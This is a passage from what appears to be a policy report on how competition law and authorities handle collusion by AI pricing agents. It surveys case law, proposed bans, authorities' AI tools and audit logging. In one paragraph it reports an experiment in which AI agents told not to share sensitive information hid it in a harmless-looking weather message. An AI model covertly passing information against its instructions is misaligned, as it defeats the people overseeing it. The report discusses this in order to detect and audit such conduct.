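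In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that the hotels sent Cendyn current private data and that its software combined the data to recommend a rate to each hotel. They also pointed to a change in behaviour, since casino hotels used to sell rooms cheaply to attract gamblers. That makes high room prices harder to explain as each hotel's own best choice.

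A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no "rim", an agreement connecting the hotels to one another as well as to the supplier. In July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal. Plaintiffs who rely on circumstantial evidence have to allege something beyond parallel prices, such as a motive to conspire or conduct against a hotel's own interests, and the court found that these guests had alleged enough. The case can now continue, but the guests still have to prove what they allege.

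In both cases, the guests alleged that hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations, so a high acceptance rate evidently does not decide the outcome. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among courts that such claims can proceed if the software pooled competitors' confidential data, and fail if it did not. This test is convenient for an authority facing an opaque system, because the authority can trace data without explaining how the system set its prices. But the test does not cover agents that learn from public prices alone.

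### Concerted practices in the EU and the UK

EU courts define an agreement as a "concurrence of wills". A concerted practice requires less, but the firms must have had direct or indirect contact and then acted on it. Once an authority has proved the contact, the courts presume that firms that stayed in the market took account of what they learned.

In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice applied these rules to shared software. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a common online booking system. Its administrator sent them a message saying the system would cap discounts at 3%, then changed the software to do so. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in, unless it had publicly objected or reported the matter, or could rebut the presumption in another way, such as showing that it regularly gave bigger discounts. But the authority could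 not infer that an agency knew of the message merely because the administrator had sent it.

Another ruling from the same year, *VM Remonts*, comes closer to covering a firm that knew only what was likely to happen. A contractor helped three companies prepare bids to supply food to Latvian schools, and used one company's bid to set the prices in the other two. The court held that a company may be liable for an outside contractor's conduct if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the anticompetitive plan and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the plan and accepted the risk.

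The last of these could apply to a hotel that chooses not to find out what its software supplier does with competitors' data. UK law follows similar principles, and the CMA warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. But foreseeing a risk makes a firm liable only if an authority can also prove the coordination itself. If two agents only watched each other's public prices, there was no contact for their owners to foresee. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, treats this as a gap in Article 101.

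### Whether a firm answers for its software

Some lawyers think the existing law is enough because firms are responsible for the tools they use. Harrington quotes a 2017 article by Gosselin and colleagues, who argued that it is "no defense" for a company to say its algorithms learned anticompetitive behaviour without its knowledge, since programmers can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, also said that year that firms would be held responsible for what their automated systems do.

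The rules on employees support this view. An American company can be criminally liable for an employee's antitrust offence even if the employee disobeyed its instructions. In the EU, a company is liable if someone authorised to act for it took part in the infringement, whether or not senior managers knew. It would be odd if a firm could avoid all responsibility by replacing its pricing manager with an AI agent.

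*Brave new world of robot cartels* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017) objects that punishing companies for designing such software is like sentencing a gun manufacturer for a murder someone else committed. The comparison might suit a software developer, but a station owner who runs an agent for profit is more like the person holding the gun.

Harrington's objection is stronger. Under a rule that treats the agent's conduct as the firm's, a court must still decide whether that conduct was illegal. If a human manager could lawfully have matched or punished a rival's price cut, the firm has done nothing unlawful by having software do the same. An instruction to comply with the Sherman Act would prohibit the software only from communicating in ways that the law forbids to managers.

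Such an instruction could still matter, because agents may find ways to communicate. The CMA mentions an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. If two pricing agents did this, their owners would have a poor defence. Harrington accepts that programs would not comply with the law if they coordinated through arbitrary messages unrelated to competition.

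The line between a price and a message is not always clear, though. In the 1990s the Justice Department accused US airlines of negotiating fares through codes and expiry dates in a shared fare database. An auditor should look for messages in the agents' tool-call records and for features of prices that no customer would care about. If neither exists, holding firms responsible for their software does not make tacit collusion an offence.

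A firm's knowledge can also affect its penalty. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company that had never heard of algorithmic collusion might once have argued that it had acted neither intentionally nor negligently. That argument is harder to make now that experiments on such collusion are well known and the CMA tells businesses to understand the technology they rely on.

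### Abuse without intent

Dominance cases are better suited to opaque systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September 2026, cover conduct by dominant firms that excludes competitors. Abuse is an objective concept, so the Commission generally does not have to show that a firm intended to distort competition. It assesses whether the conduct is capable of excluding rivals and whether it departs from "competition on the merits", which means competing through things like lower prices and better products.

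Predatory pricing is a partial exception. Suppose a dominant online shop lets an AI system set the price of a kettle. The average variable cost, which covers the costs that rise with each kettle sold, is £20. The average total cost, which also includes a share of fixed costs, is £26.

| Price of the kettle | Is it predatory? | Does the Commission have to prove a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| £18 | Yes, because each sale makes a loss | No |
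| £23 | Only as part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition | Yes |
| £28 | No | Not relevant |

When the shop charges £18, the law treats eliminating competitors as its only economic aim. The Commission does not have to show that the shop could recover its losses later. This matters because the agents in Parekh's experiments excluded rivals but were not especially good at maximising profit.

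At a price of £23, the Commission needs evidence of a plan. Direct evidence includes e-mails, minutes and other statements made within the company at the time. Indirect evidence includes how long the low prices lasted and whether they targeted particular customers. If the system charged £23 only in towns where a new competitor had opened, and raised the price whenever an auditor removed that competitor from its inputs, the indirect evidence would be strong. A reasoning trace that proposed keeping prices low until the competitor closed would look like a statement made within the company. But the guidelines do not address whether a plan can exist only in software, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

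Conduct other than pricing avoids this difficulty. Suppose a dominant marketplace's ranking system has learned to demote sellers who also trade on a rival platform. An auditor could demonstrate the demotion by comparing matched pairs of sellers, and estimate how much traffic the demoted sellers lose. The Commission does not have to find out who wanted the sellers demoted, but it must link the conduct to its possible effects. The Court of Justice confirmed in July 2026, in a case about Google's Android system, that the Commission may rely on a range of evidence to do this and need not use any single method.

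The marketplace could then try to justify the demotion, for example by showing that its benefits to customers outweigh the harm. Opacity hurts the firm at this stage, because a marketplace that does not know why its system demotes certain sellers would have to find a benefit afterwards and prove it. Kakaku.com, by contrast, won its appeal because it could explain why it had changed its restaurant scores.

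The law firm Freshfields complains that the guidelines favour the parts of EU case law that make enforcement easier, and do not summarise the rest neutrally. The guidelines also do not bind the courts. But the Commission can cite several Court of Justice judgments on intent, so that part of the guidelines looks secure.

US law requires more proof than EU law. A claimant alleging attempted monopolisation must prove a specific intent to monopolise, and one alleging predatory pricing must prove that the firm was likely to recover its losses. A firm whose AI agent destroyed a competitor to no one's benefit might therefore break EU law but not US law.

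### Algorithms and collective dominance

Two or more firms can also be dominant together. This is called collective dominance, and tacit coordination can be enough to create it, without any agreement or corporate link. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission expanded this part of the guidelines in the final version. It looks at four conditions:

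- The firms can arrive at a common policy. This is usually easier for similar firms, but the Commission thinks that algorithms supplied by platforms or other third parties may help even dissimilar ones.
- Each firm can see whether the others are following the policy. AI and algorithms may make this possible in markets that would otherwise be less transparent.
- A credible deterrent keeps firms from breaking ranks. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone made a threat or carried one out.
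- Competitors and customers outside the group cannot undermine the coordination.

A technical audit could supply much of this evidence. An experiment that forces a price cut, like the one described earlier for the Leeds hotels, would provide more evidence of a deterrent than the European Commission needs. In a footnote, the Commission predicts that, as algorithms spread, tacit coordination may more often lead to findings of collective dominance. It cites no judgment to support this and admits that it has rarely enforced Article 102 against collective dominance based on tacit coordination.

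Dominance is legal, so the Commission must prove an abuse as well as collective dominance. One firm's conduct can be enough if it is a manifestation of the joint dominant position. These guidelines deal only with abuses that exclude competitors. If two coordinated firms overcharge customers without excluding competitors, the Commission would have to bring an excessive-pricing case, which it very rarely does.

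### Remedies without a breach

In a UK market investigation, the CMA asks whether some feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. If so, it can order firms to change their conduct or sell part of their business, without finding that anyone broke the law.

The CMA's predecessor used this power against coordination in the cement industry. In 2014 it concluded, without having to find a secret meeting, that the structure of the British market and the conduct of the leading producers allowed them to coordinate. It ordered one producer, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant. It also restricted the publication of recent market data and stopped suppliers from sending customers general letters announcing price increases, which competitors could learn from.

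The same approach could work for pricing agents. For example, the CMA might let them see only averages of a rival's recent prices, which stopped the collusion in some of the simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues. However, a badly chosen remedy could do harm, even if it looks sensible. Studies of Western Australia suggest that this is a risk with ordering all petrol stations to change prices once a day, at the same time.

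A market investigation normally takes up to 18 months, and the agents may have changed several times by the end. The CMA cannot fine the firms for past conduct, so the prospect of an investigation deters them less than a cartel case would. Germany's competition authority has had a similar power since 2023. The European Commission considered one in 2020 but did not adopt it.

### Harrington's proposed ban on certain strategies

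Harrington wants to make the strategy itself illegal. Courts focused on communication because they could not observe a manager's strategy, but when software sets the price, the strategy is "in principle, observable". He proposes a list of prohibited pricing algorithms. A firm that used one would be liable without proof of communication or knowledge, and an authority could establish its use by reading the code or by testing what prices the program sets for different inputs.

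Harrington illustrates this with two firms that can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 4 if both charge the high price, and 2 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Suppose each firm's program charges the high price until someone undercuts it, and the low price from then on. A firm that undercuts gains 2 once but loses 2 in every later period. In this market, Harrington would prohibit any program whose price depends on the rival's past prices.

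He does not recommend that rule for real markets, where a firm may need its rivals' prices to estimate demand. To find a better one, he proposes running simulations and identifying features that programs have when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. Researchers would then repeat the simulations with those features banned, to see whether the ban made high prices rarer without distorting competitive ones.

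A ban can go wrong by missing collusive programs or by catching competitive ones. Harrington compares the two risks with a ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of collusive programs that the ban catches ÷ share of competitive programs that it catches

Suppose a narrow ban catches 60% of collusive programs and 2% of competitive ones, a ratio of 30. A wider ban that catches 90% and 15% has a ratio of only 6. The narrow ban misses 40% of collusive programs, so it is not necessarily better. But with a low ratio, a court would either convict many innocent firms or demand so much proof that the ban had little effect.

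Harrington is fairly optimistic that a good list exists. Firms use pricing software to estimate demand, react quickly to market changes and tailor prices to customers, none of which requires influencing rivals' future prices. Tailored prices may make collusion harder, because rivals cannot easily see them.

Later experiments make the distinction seem less clear. Tran and Yu showed that even a seller that maximizes only its current profit partly follows a rival's price cut, so a ban on responding to cuts would prohibit ordinary competition. Eschenbaum and Meylahn gave trained programs new partners and found that a program can collude with one rival and compete with another. A firm might therefore test its program, find nothing wrong, and be in breach next month because a competitor had changed its software. A cautious firm might give up learning software, and customers would lose the price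 cuts that good software would have made.

Hartline and colleagues add a mathematical objection to broader bans. In their 2026 paper on regulation, they study algorithms that learn to leave no calibrated regret and so would pass their audit. They prove that, for a broad class of opponents, there are games in which play between such algorithms keeps generating information valuable to the players. A rule against every implicit exchange of information would therefore also prohibit algorithms that compete well, and they criticise recent laws in California and New York on this ground. The proof constructs particular games, so it does not show that the problem arises in every market. The objection also matters less for Harrington's proposal, which targets rewards and punishments rather than information in general.

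The proposal also needs a legal basis. Since the Sherman Act requires an agreement, Harrington suggests treating prohibited algorithms as unfair methods of competition under section 5 of the FTC Act. He would also accept a milder version in which the FTC weighed each algorithm's benefits against its tendency to promote collusion. But the FTC has lost cases when it used section 5 without proving an agreement, so new legislation would be much safer. With a precise list of prohibited algorithms, firms would at least know what to avoid, and they could program their software to test itself regularly.

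### The two petrol stations

The authority's case against the two owners depends heavily on which route it takes.

| Route | What the audit contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| US: section 1 of the Sherman Act | Proof that each agent punishes price cuts | Communication, or a common plan that both owners joined |
| EU and UK: concerted practice | The same | Direct or indirect contact |
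| EU: collective dominance | Evidence of transparency and a deterrent | A large enough market, joint dominance and an abuse |
| UK: market investigation | Evidence that coordination harms competition | A remedy that works |
| Harrington's ban | Proof of the prohibited strategy | A law that contains the ban |

Under the first two routes, learning what the agents do would not make the owners liable. Suppose the authority shows them its results and they leave the agents running. They now know that the agents punish price cuts and that drivers pay too much. But they still have not communicated with each other, and a human manager could lawfully follow the same strategy. The case against them would be much stronger, even if they had been unaware of the conduct, if the logs showed that the agents had exchanged messages or that both suppliers had used one station's private sales data to advise the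 other.

Article 102 applies only to dominance in a substantial part of the EU's market, so two stations in one town would be too small. If they were national chains that together dominated the market, high prices alone would leave the Commission with the difficult excessive-pricing case. But if a new chain opened and the two chains' pricing agents kept prices below variable cost until it closed, the Commission could argue that they had abused a collective dominant position. With prices that low, it would not have to prove that anyone had planned to drive the new chain out.

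In the UK, the CMA could investigate the chains' market without waiting for a newcomer to fail. It could order the chains to retrain their agents or restrict the data the agents receive. The chains would keep the extra 5 cents a litre they had already earned, and drivers who wanted it back would have no finding of infringement to rely on.

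## Staff, outside experts and AI tools inside the authorities

To run the Leeds experiment in a real case, an authority would need engineers to get two hotels' pricing systems working again and economists to estimate how guests respond to prices. It would probably need them for months, while they were also needed on other cases. Many authorities only recently began hiring such people.

### How many specialists authorities have

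The OECD's international figures are a few years old. 11 of 35 surveyed authorities had a data unit at the end of 2019, and 19 of 32 had one in 2022. Among those that reported a share, data scientists made up between 0% and 12% of competition staff, not counting administrators. Poland had the highest share, the CMA had 6%, the European Commission's competition department 5% and France's authority 1%.

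These percentages are only a rough guide. Austria counted the IT staff who recover evidence from computers, and Mexico's data scientists could also be lawyers or economists. Brazil reported 0%, although its authority had already used its own cartel-detection software to help open an investigation. Data scientists also work on mergers and market studies, so only some of them would be free to test a pricing agent.

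More recent figures cover whole agencies. In the United States, the FTC used 1,292 full-time posts in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) proposed reducing the agency to 1,100 posts and cutting its budget by $42.1 million. The law firm Epstein Becker Green noted that the FTC's Bureau of Competition would lose 51 posts, 17 of them in enforcement unrelated to mergers. Congress approved the lower budget of $383.6 million.

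By April 2026 the FTC was seeking to regain lost funding. It requested $426.7 million and 1,183 posts, 600 of them for competition work, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the increase would pay for expensive lawsuits and for more economists, lawyers and paralegals.

The Justice Department (DOJ) has also cut back. DOJ figures put its Antitrust Division's staff at 721 in 2026, down from 787, with 741 planned for 2027. The division says in its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* that it must invest in data scientists and technologists because a typical investigation now involves millions of records. More than half of the posts it requested are for attorneys. According to the law firm Steptoe, a House subcommittee has since backed a record budget of $313 million for the division.

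Even with more money, authorities might not be able to build a team that can audit AI. Groza's *Leveraging Computational Tools in Antitrust Enforcement* lists recruiting and keeping staff among their main difficulties. An engineer who can restore and test a pricing agent could also work for the company that sells it.

### Technical units in London, Brussels and Washington

The CMA has been building its own technical staff since 2019. Its Data, Technology and Insight directorate now includes data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists, digital forensics specialists and experts in business strategy and finance. This mix would suit an audit of an opaque system. A forensics specialist could preserve the hotel chain's agent, an engineer could run it, and someone who knows the hotel business could judge whether the chain's explanation was plausible.

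The directorate works on live cases alongside the CMA's lawyers and economists. The CMA is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, using machine learning and AI agents as well as older methods. It also uses AI agents to look for breaches of consumer law across the economy. These breaches are easier to detect, because anyone can find a hidden fee by checking the website but can't tell from a price alone whether it is above the competitive level.

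The European Commission's competition department has created the post of Chief Technology Officer. Its organisation chart of 1 September (European Commission, 2026) shows that the computer scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye holds the post and has his own unit for data analysis and technology. A separate unit builds software for investigators. The chief economist, who has two units, has long held a similar position, so the change gives technologists their own say in cases.

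The department is also reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale (Wiggers, *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026). In March 2026 Linsey McCallum, then the department's acting head, said the review had picked up apparent "red flags", including "maybe some anomalous pricing contact" (Crofts, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*, 2026). If she meant contact between competitors, the review may be finding conduct that Article 101 already covers.

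The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023. According to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, the agency planned to hire about 12 people, roughly doubling its number of technologists. That implies about 24 in an agency of some 1,200, or 2%. The office still exists and supports both competition and consumer cases. The FTC's 2027 budget summary lists posts by goal, not profession, so it does not show how many technologists remain after the cuts.

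### Pooled teams, hired experts and monitors

A small authority may not have enough algorithm cases to keep a specialist team busy. Singapore has a central team of data scientists and software engineers who help departments across the government, and the OECD suggests that other countries could pool their experts similarly. The competition authority would get better engineers than it could afford alone, but it might have to wait for their help. Engineers who work across government would also need someone to explain competition issues, such as why a firm can match a rival's price cut innocently.

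Authorities can also share knowledge. In January 2026 the EU began to co-fund DICE, a project that offers workshops, online courses and practical sessions on AI to 15 competition authorities. The CMA chairs a group of technologists from authorities around the world, and works with other British regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Confidentiality rules make it harder to share evidence, but authorities could avoid much of this problem by sharing test software instead. One authority could write the program for the forced price cut, and the others could run it on systems from their own cases.

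An authority can hire an expert for a single case, as the Australian authority did against Trivago. It gets the skills it needs, and the expert can be cross-examined in court. But someone at the authority still has to ask the right question, since Trivago's expert used a different method and reached a very different answer. The OECD also mentions commercial firms that audit algorithms. They may have more experience than the authority, but their other clients could include the suspect or its software supplier, so the authority would have to check for conflicts of interest.

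A monitor usually starts work when the investigation ends. RealPage's proposed settlement would last seven years, according to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, so its monitor could follow the software through many rounds of retraining, which an expert who tested one version before trial could not do. However, the monitor checks only whether the company complies with the terms the parties agreed.

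### Screening markets

Authorities have made the most progress using AI to detect bid rigging, in which firms that should compete for a contract secretly decide who will win. Public buyers keep records of bids, and past cases provide examples of proven cartels. Spain's authority uses a machine-learning tool called BRAVA to classify bids as suspicious or normal. According to *Levelling the playing field?*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the tool has played a part in cases that led to sanctions.

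The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) describes similar tools elsewhere. Korea's system has run since 2006 and collects data from 1,042 public bodies, but over the past eight years it has helped identify only ten cases. Brazil's software, Cérebro ("the brain"), looks for patterns such as bidders taking turns to win and documents with the same wording. It led to an investigation of 14 companies over more than 500 firefighting tenders in 2018. In 2025 it contributed to proceedings against 16 companies and 15 people over engineering contracts.

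Other tools are still being tested or developed. The CMA has tested its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, BRIT, with several government departments, and the pilots have begun to produce leads. Portugal is finishing a tool called Screen-IT for staff who cannot program. Spain is developing ATENEA, an AI agent that would interpret what BRAVA flags.

A lack of data seems to limit these tools more than a lack of good methods. In the UK, nobody collects losing bids centrally, although a screen needs them to detect bidders who never meant to win. Germany's economics ministry proposed a law in June 2026 that would let the competition authority screen procurement data without prior suspicion, and Ireland is preparing a bill on access to such data. *Computational Antitrust Worldwide* (Schrepel and Ribera Martinez, 2026), which gathered accounts from 30 authorities, also found that access to data was a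 bigger obstacle than technique.

Pricing algorithms make this shortage worse. Chile's authority monitors the prices of more than 80,000 products, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Competition Agencies Compute. The Law Still Assumes They Read*, but public prices do not show firms' costs or sales. Hofmann and Lorenzoni (2023), in *Future Challenges for Automation in Competition Law Enforcement*, report that Greece's authority wanted those figures for its own price-monitoring tool. France's authority told Hofmann and Lorenzoni that it had no suitable examples to train a machine-learning model.

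Before it inspected Michelin and other tyre makers in 2024, the European Commission used AI software to search hundreds of thousands of public statements and earnings calls for possible signals about future prices. Staff then read what the software had flagged.

### What an accuracy figure means

Spain has reported that BRAVA's models classify bids correctly at least 90% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how rare collusion is. In the earlier example of 1,000 petrol markets, the screen flagged 16 of the 20 collusive ones but also 49 innocent ones, so only about a quarter of its flags were correct.

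That screen would still classify 947 of the 1,000 markets correctly, an accuracy of 94.7%. A screen that never flagged anything would score 98%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for something rare. An authority needs to know the *recall*, the share of collusive markets that the screen catches (here 80%), and the *precision*, the share of flags that are correct (here 25%). Schrepel and Ribera Martinez report that authorities have begun to publish such figures, which they almost never did in earlier surveys.

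Small changes in the false-alarm rate make a large difference to the result:

| Screen | Collusive markets flagged | Innocent markets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| First screen, followed by an independent check with the same error rates | 13 | 2 | Over 80% |
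| First screen, used only on 100 markets that include all 20 collusive ones | 16 | 4 | 80% |

The second row shows what a success rate of 90% could mean if it applied equally to collusive and innocent markets. The screen would find two more collusive markets than the one in the first row, but would raise twice as many false alarms.

False alarms also use up scarce staff. If each flag took an economist two weeks to investigate, the first screen would create two and a half years of work for one person, including nearly two years on innocent markets. A second check would reduce this work only if its errors were different. For example, two tests that did not account for a rise in card-payment fees would flag the same innocent stations. Complaints and tips from insiders can help more, because they narrow the search to markets where collusion is more likely, as in the last row.

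Screens also tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar cases. Researchers with data on 73 known cartels in seven European countries got 97% of cases right when they trained and tested a model on a single cartel, but only 70% to 84% across different cartels and countries. The CMA reports that their model found patterns associated with collusion in around a third of the roughly 3.3 million contracts it was applied to.

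When the CMA estimated the cost of bid rigging in the UK, it assumed that bid rigging affects 2% of public procurement. If it affected 2% of those 3.3 million contracts, at least 94% of the flags would be wrong. The CMA considers 2% a conservative assumption, so the share of wrong flags may be lower. But nobody can calculate a screen's precision in real use without knowing roughly how common collusion is, and secret cartels are hard to count.

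### Sorting documents

Investigators also use AI to find the few documents that matter among millions. Greece's authority analyses data about seized e-mails, such as who wrote to whom, to find out which companies were in contact. Staff at France's authority can use a language model to get answers from its database of past cases. In May 2026, ComplexDiscovery relayed a report that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division was using AI in investigations.

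Lithuania's authority tested a tool that looks for signs of collusion and unusual patterns in how people write to each other. With the tool, one search for evidence took a week, while similar searches typically take several months. Overall, the results were mixed but promising.

Luxembourg's authority is still building its tool. It has worked with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) since 2024, at first on a digital assistant. In September 2026 the two announced a second phase (Chronicle.lu, *AI Collaboration to Accelerate Competition Investigations in Luxembourg*, 2026). They plan a prototype in which AI agents search large sets of documents for patterns and other software displays the links between them. The researchers will compare language models with other methods and measure the time saved and the quality of the results. The authority's staff will still make the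 legal assessments.

Measuring the quality of a document-review tool will be difficult because important documents are so rare. Suppose an authority seizes a million documents, 100 of which matter, and its tool discards 990,000. Staff read 1,000 of the discarded documents at random and find nothing important. This is weak evidence that the tool works, because even if it had discarded all 100, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one. A better test would be to hide some incriminating messages from old cases among the documents and count how many the tool finds.

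Faster document searches help less when no person made the decision. The hotel chain's staff may have written nothing about the £118 room, but its agent may have written a reasoning trace for every room on every night, far more text than investigators could read. A language model could pick out the traces that mention a competitor or a price war. The authority would then have to check whether the agent acted on them, since some agents in the pricing experiments wrote about retaliation but never retaliated.

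### Reading code and simulating markets

The OECD warns that reading code by hand, as the Australian authority did in the Trivago case, is slow and may not prove harm, especially if a system's effects depend on its data. Language models could speed up the reading considerably, and their answers are easy to check. If a model flags line 412 as an instruction never to undercut a named rival, an official can read that line. There is little public sign that authorities use AI on a suspect's code in this way, although Hofmann and Lorenzoni quote a scholar who wants authorities to "fight technology with technology" by reverse-engineering firms' algorithms.

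Italy's authority tried something similar without access to the code. It trained a model on public data from Amazon to predict which seller would win the Buy Box, then examined which factors the model relied on, and found that price and customer reviews were not always decisive. It could do this without alerting Amazon or asking it for anything. But like the ACCC's expert in the Trivago case, the authority was studying its own imitation of the software, which can predict the winners correctly while relying on different factors from the ones Amazon's software uses.

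The most ambitious idea is for the authority to simulate a market by running copies of all the sellers' systems and watching how they respond to one another. Hofmann and Lorenzoni doubt that authorities can supervise markets run by machine learning without such "supervisory" AI. They add that it would need a record of the information each algorithm had, and each decision it took, at any given time. In 2023, they knew of no product or service market where such records were required.

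The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *Fifth Computational Antitrust Report, launch conference in Paris* (2026) reports that agencies have started to run experiments on algorithmic collusion instead of just commenting on it. An authority can learn a lot by running test agents in an invented market, including which prompts and data feeds to suspect. But it would need access to the firms' own systems to prove what happened in Leeds.

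| Task | In use | On trial or in development | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening markets | Tools in Spain, Korea, Brazil and Chile | CMA's BRIT, Portugal's Screen-IT, Spain's ATENEA | New access to procurement data in Germany and Ireland |
| Sorting documents | Tools in Greece and France | Lithuania's review tool, Luxembourg's project with LIST | |
| Reading or imitating algorithms | Code review by people | Italy's model of the Buy Box | AI that reverse-engineers a suspect's system |
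| Simulating markets | | Experiments on algorithmic collusion | Copies of a whole market's pricing systems |

### When one opaque system judges another

A firm accused based on an AI tool's findings will probably object that the authority cannot explain its system either. How serious this objection is depends on how the authority uses the findings. A customs officer does not need to know how a dog recognises cocaine, because she can open the suitcase. Likewise, an e-mail that a language model found among a million others proves as much as one that an official found. The firm can read it, dispute its meaning and call its author as a witness.

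Authorities can use AI more easily to start a case than to prove one. To inspect Michelin, the Commission needed serious grounds for suspicion, not proof of a cartel. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes from the General Court's ruling that the AI screening was legitimate because staff had reviewed the results.

Collusion between learning systems is harder to prove than collusion between people. When a screen flags a group of bidders, officials can look for messages or a confession, but if it flags two pricing agents, they may find only more statistics. The authority then needs evidence that the firms can reproduce, such as the result of forcing a price cut in a copy of the market. Officials can use an opaque tool to decide which price cut to try, as long as the result does not depend on trusting the tool.

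In the EU, accused firms have a right to see the authority's file, and the authority must give reasons for its decision. Hofmann and Lorenzoni say it is unclear whether the right of access covers the raw data behind an AI search. They also doubt that seeing the tool's code would help most firms, and worry that disclosing it could damage future investigations. The Wolters Kluwer article warns that courts may annul decisions once they start to examine how authorities used AI to produce evidence. Until courts settle the question, one can work out what a firm should be able to see by considering how it might be wrongly accused.

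An AI tool used to search documents may find a damaging message but miss the one that explains it. In the text-messaging case, a search for signs of collusion would easily have found the "colusive" e-mail, but it might have missed the earlier one that helped to clear T-Mobile. A firm can search its own files for explanatory messages, but it also needs a way, perhaps through outside lawyers, to search the files the authority took from its competitors.

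When the evidence is a statistical finding, the firm needs the data, the version and settings of the tool, and its error rates on comparable cases. It should also see the tests that found nothing. Suppose an authority runs 20 independent tests on an innocent firm, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the authority disclosed only the positive results, the evidence would look much stronger than it was.

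The firm's experts should be able to rerun a simulation with their own assumptions. If the chain's apparent punishment of its rival disappears when slightly fewer guests switch hotels, the court ought to know. To protect the rival's trade secrets, the experts might have to report only their results.

A promise that a human will make the final decision is not enough by itself. Hofmann and Lorenzoni discuss research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion more than another person's and to check it less carefully. An authority could measure this by mixing unflagged markets in with the flagged ones, without telling its staff which were which. If the staff found nearly all the markets suspicious, their review would add little protection.

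Authorities may also depend on the companies they investigate. GCR (2025), a competition law publication, names OpenAI and Microsoft among the outside suppliers of the technology that authorities use. An authority could therefore use one of OpenAI's models to examine a pricing agent built on another. Repeating important steps with a different supplier's model, or with one that runs on the authority's own computers, would be safer. Some authorities have begun to write rules about what staff may put into a model. May (2026), in *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, argues that such limits should be part of a strategy set by an authority's leadership.

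An authority also has to keep records of its own systems. Suppose its screen flags the Leeds hotels in March, and the chain challenges the inspection in December. If the authority has retrained the screen every week and kept no old versions, it can't show the court what the March version did or how often it was wrong.

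## Duties that would make firms possible to audit

In most industries, a firm can overwrite last month's pricing system without breaking any rule. But since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to test and approve the algorithms they use to trade shares and other financial products, and to record any changes. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to prevent disorderly trading and market manipulation, but several of these duties would also help an authority investigate the hotel chain's agent.

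### What financial traders have to do

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to tell their regulator so. The regulator can then ask at any time about a firm's strategies, trading limits, controls and tests. Competition authorities have no such list of firms that let software set their prices.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed rules. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm and each substantial update. For every material change, the firm must record the date, what changed, who changed it and who approved it. It must also test algorithms away from live trading, review them once a year, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. High-frequency traders must also log every order as soon as they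 send it and keep the log for five years.

These records would leave gaps in a collusion case. A firm's surveillance software must be able to replay past orders, but a replay shows only what the firm did. An auditor also needs to know what the algorithm would have done if a rival had cut its price. The order log has a field for the person or algorithm behind each decision, but none for the information the algorithm used. The annual stress test checks whether the firm's systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the past six months, but does not test how they treat competitors.

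Compliance is uneven even in this closely supervised industry. CMS's *FCA*, a law firm's summary of a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that most of the trading firms reviewed understood the rules well, but that compliance varied significantly, even allowing for differences in size and complexity.

### Decision logs and stored versions

An auditor cannot replay a decision without a log and the version of the system that made it. A duty to keep both could apply whenever software sets or recommends a price. It should apply even when a manager approves the price, or firms could avoid it by adding an approval step. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), takes this view of trading in its supervisory briefing, explaining that a trader's approval does not change the fact that an algorithm chose the price or timing of an order.

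A minimum log for the hotel chain's agent might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48213; 3 March 2026, 09:03:12 | See which hotel moved first |
| Item | Double room, Leeds, that night | Match it with rivals' prices |
| Model | Supplier, name and exact version | Restore the right system |
| Settings | Randomness setting and seed | Make a replay comparable |
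| Instructions | The full prompt | Check the goal and test the wording |
| Inputs | 60 rooms booked, £18 commission, rival at £120 | Change one input at a time |
| Source of each input | Rival's price: public website, 09:02 | Find private competitor data |
| Memory | The agent's notes at 09:03 | Restore or remove them |
| Tool calls | Searches and messages, with the results | Look for contact with other agents |
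| Output | £118, with the reasoning trace | Compare it with replays |
| Later changes | Minimum price not triggered, no override | Separate the agent's choice from a manager's |
| Approval | Who approved this version, and when | Know whom to interview |
| Result | Rooms sold and the cost per room | Estimate calibrated regret |
| Seal | A code computed from this record and the previous seal | Detect later editing |

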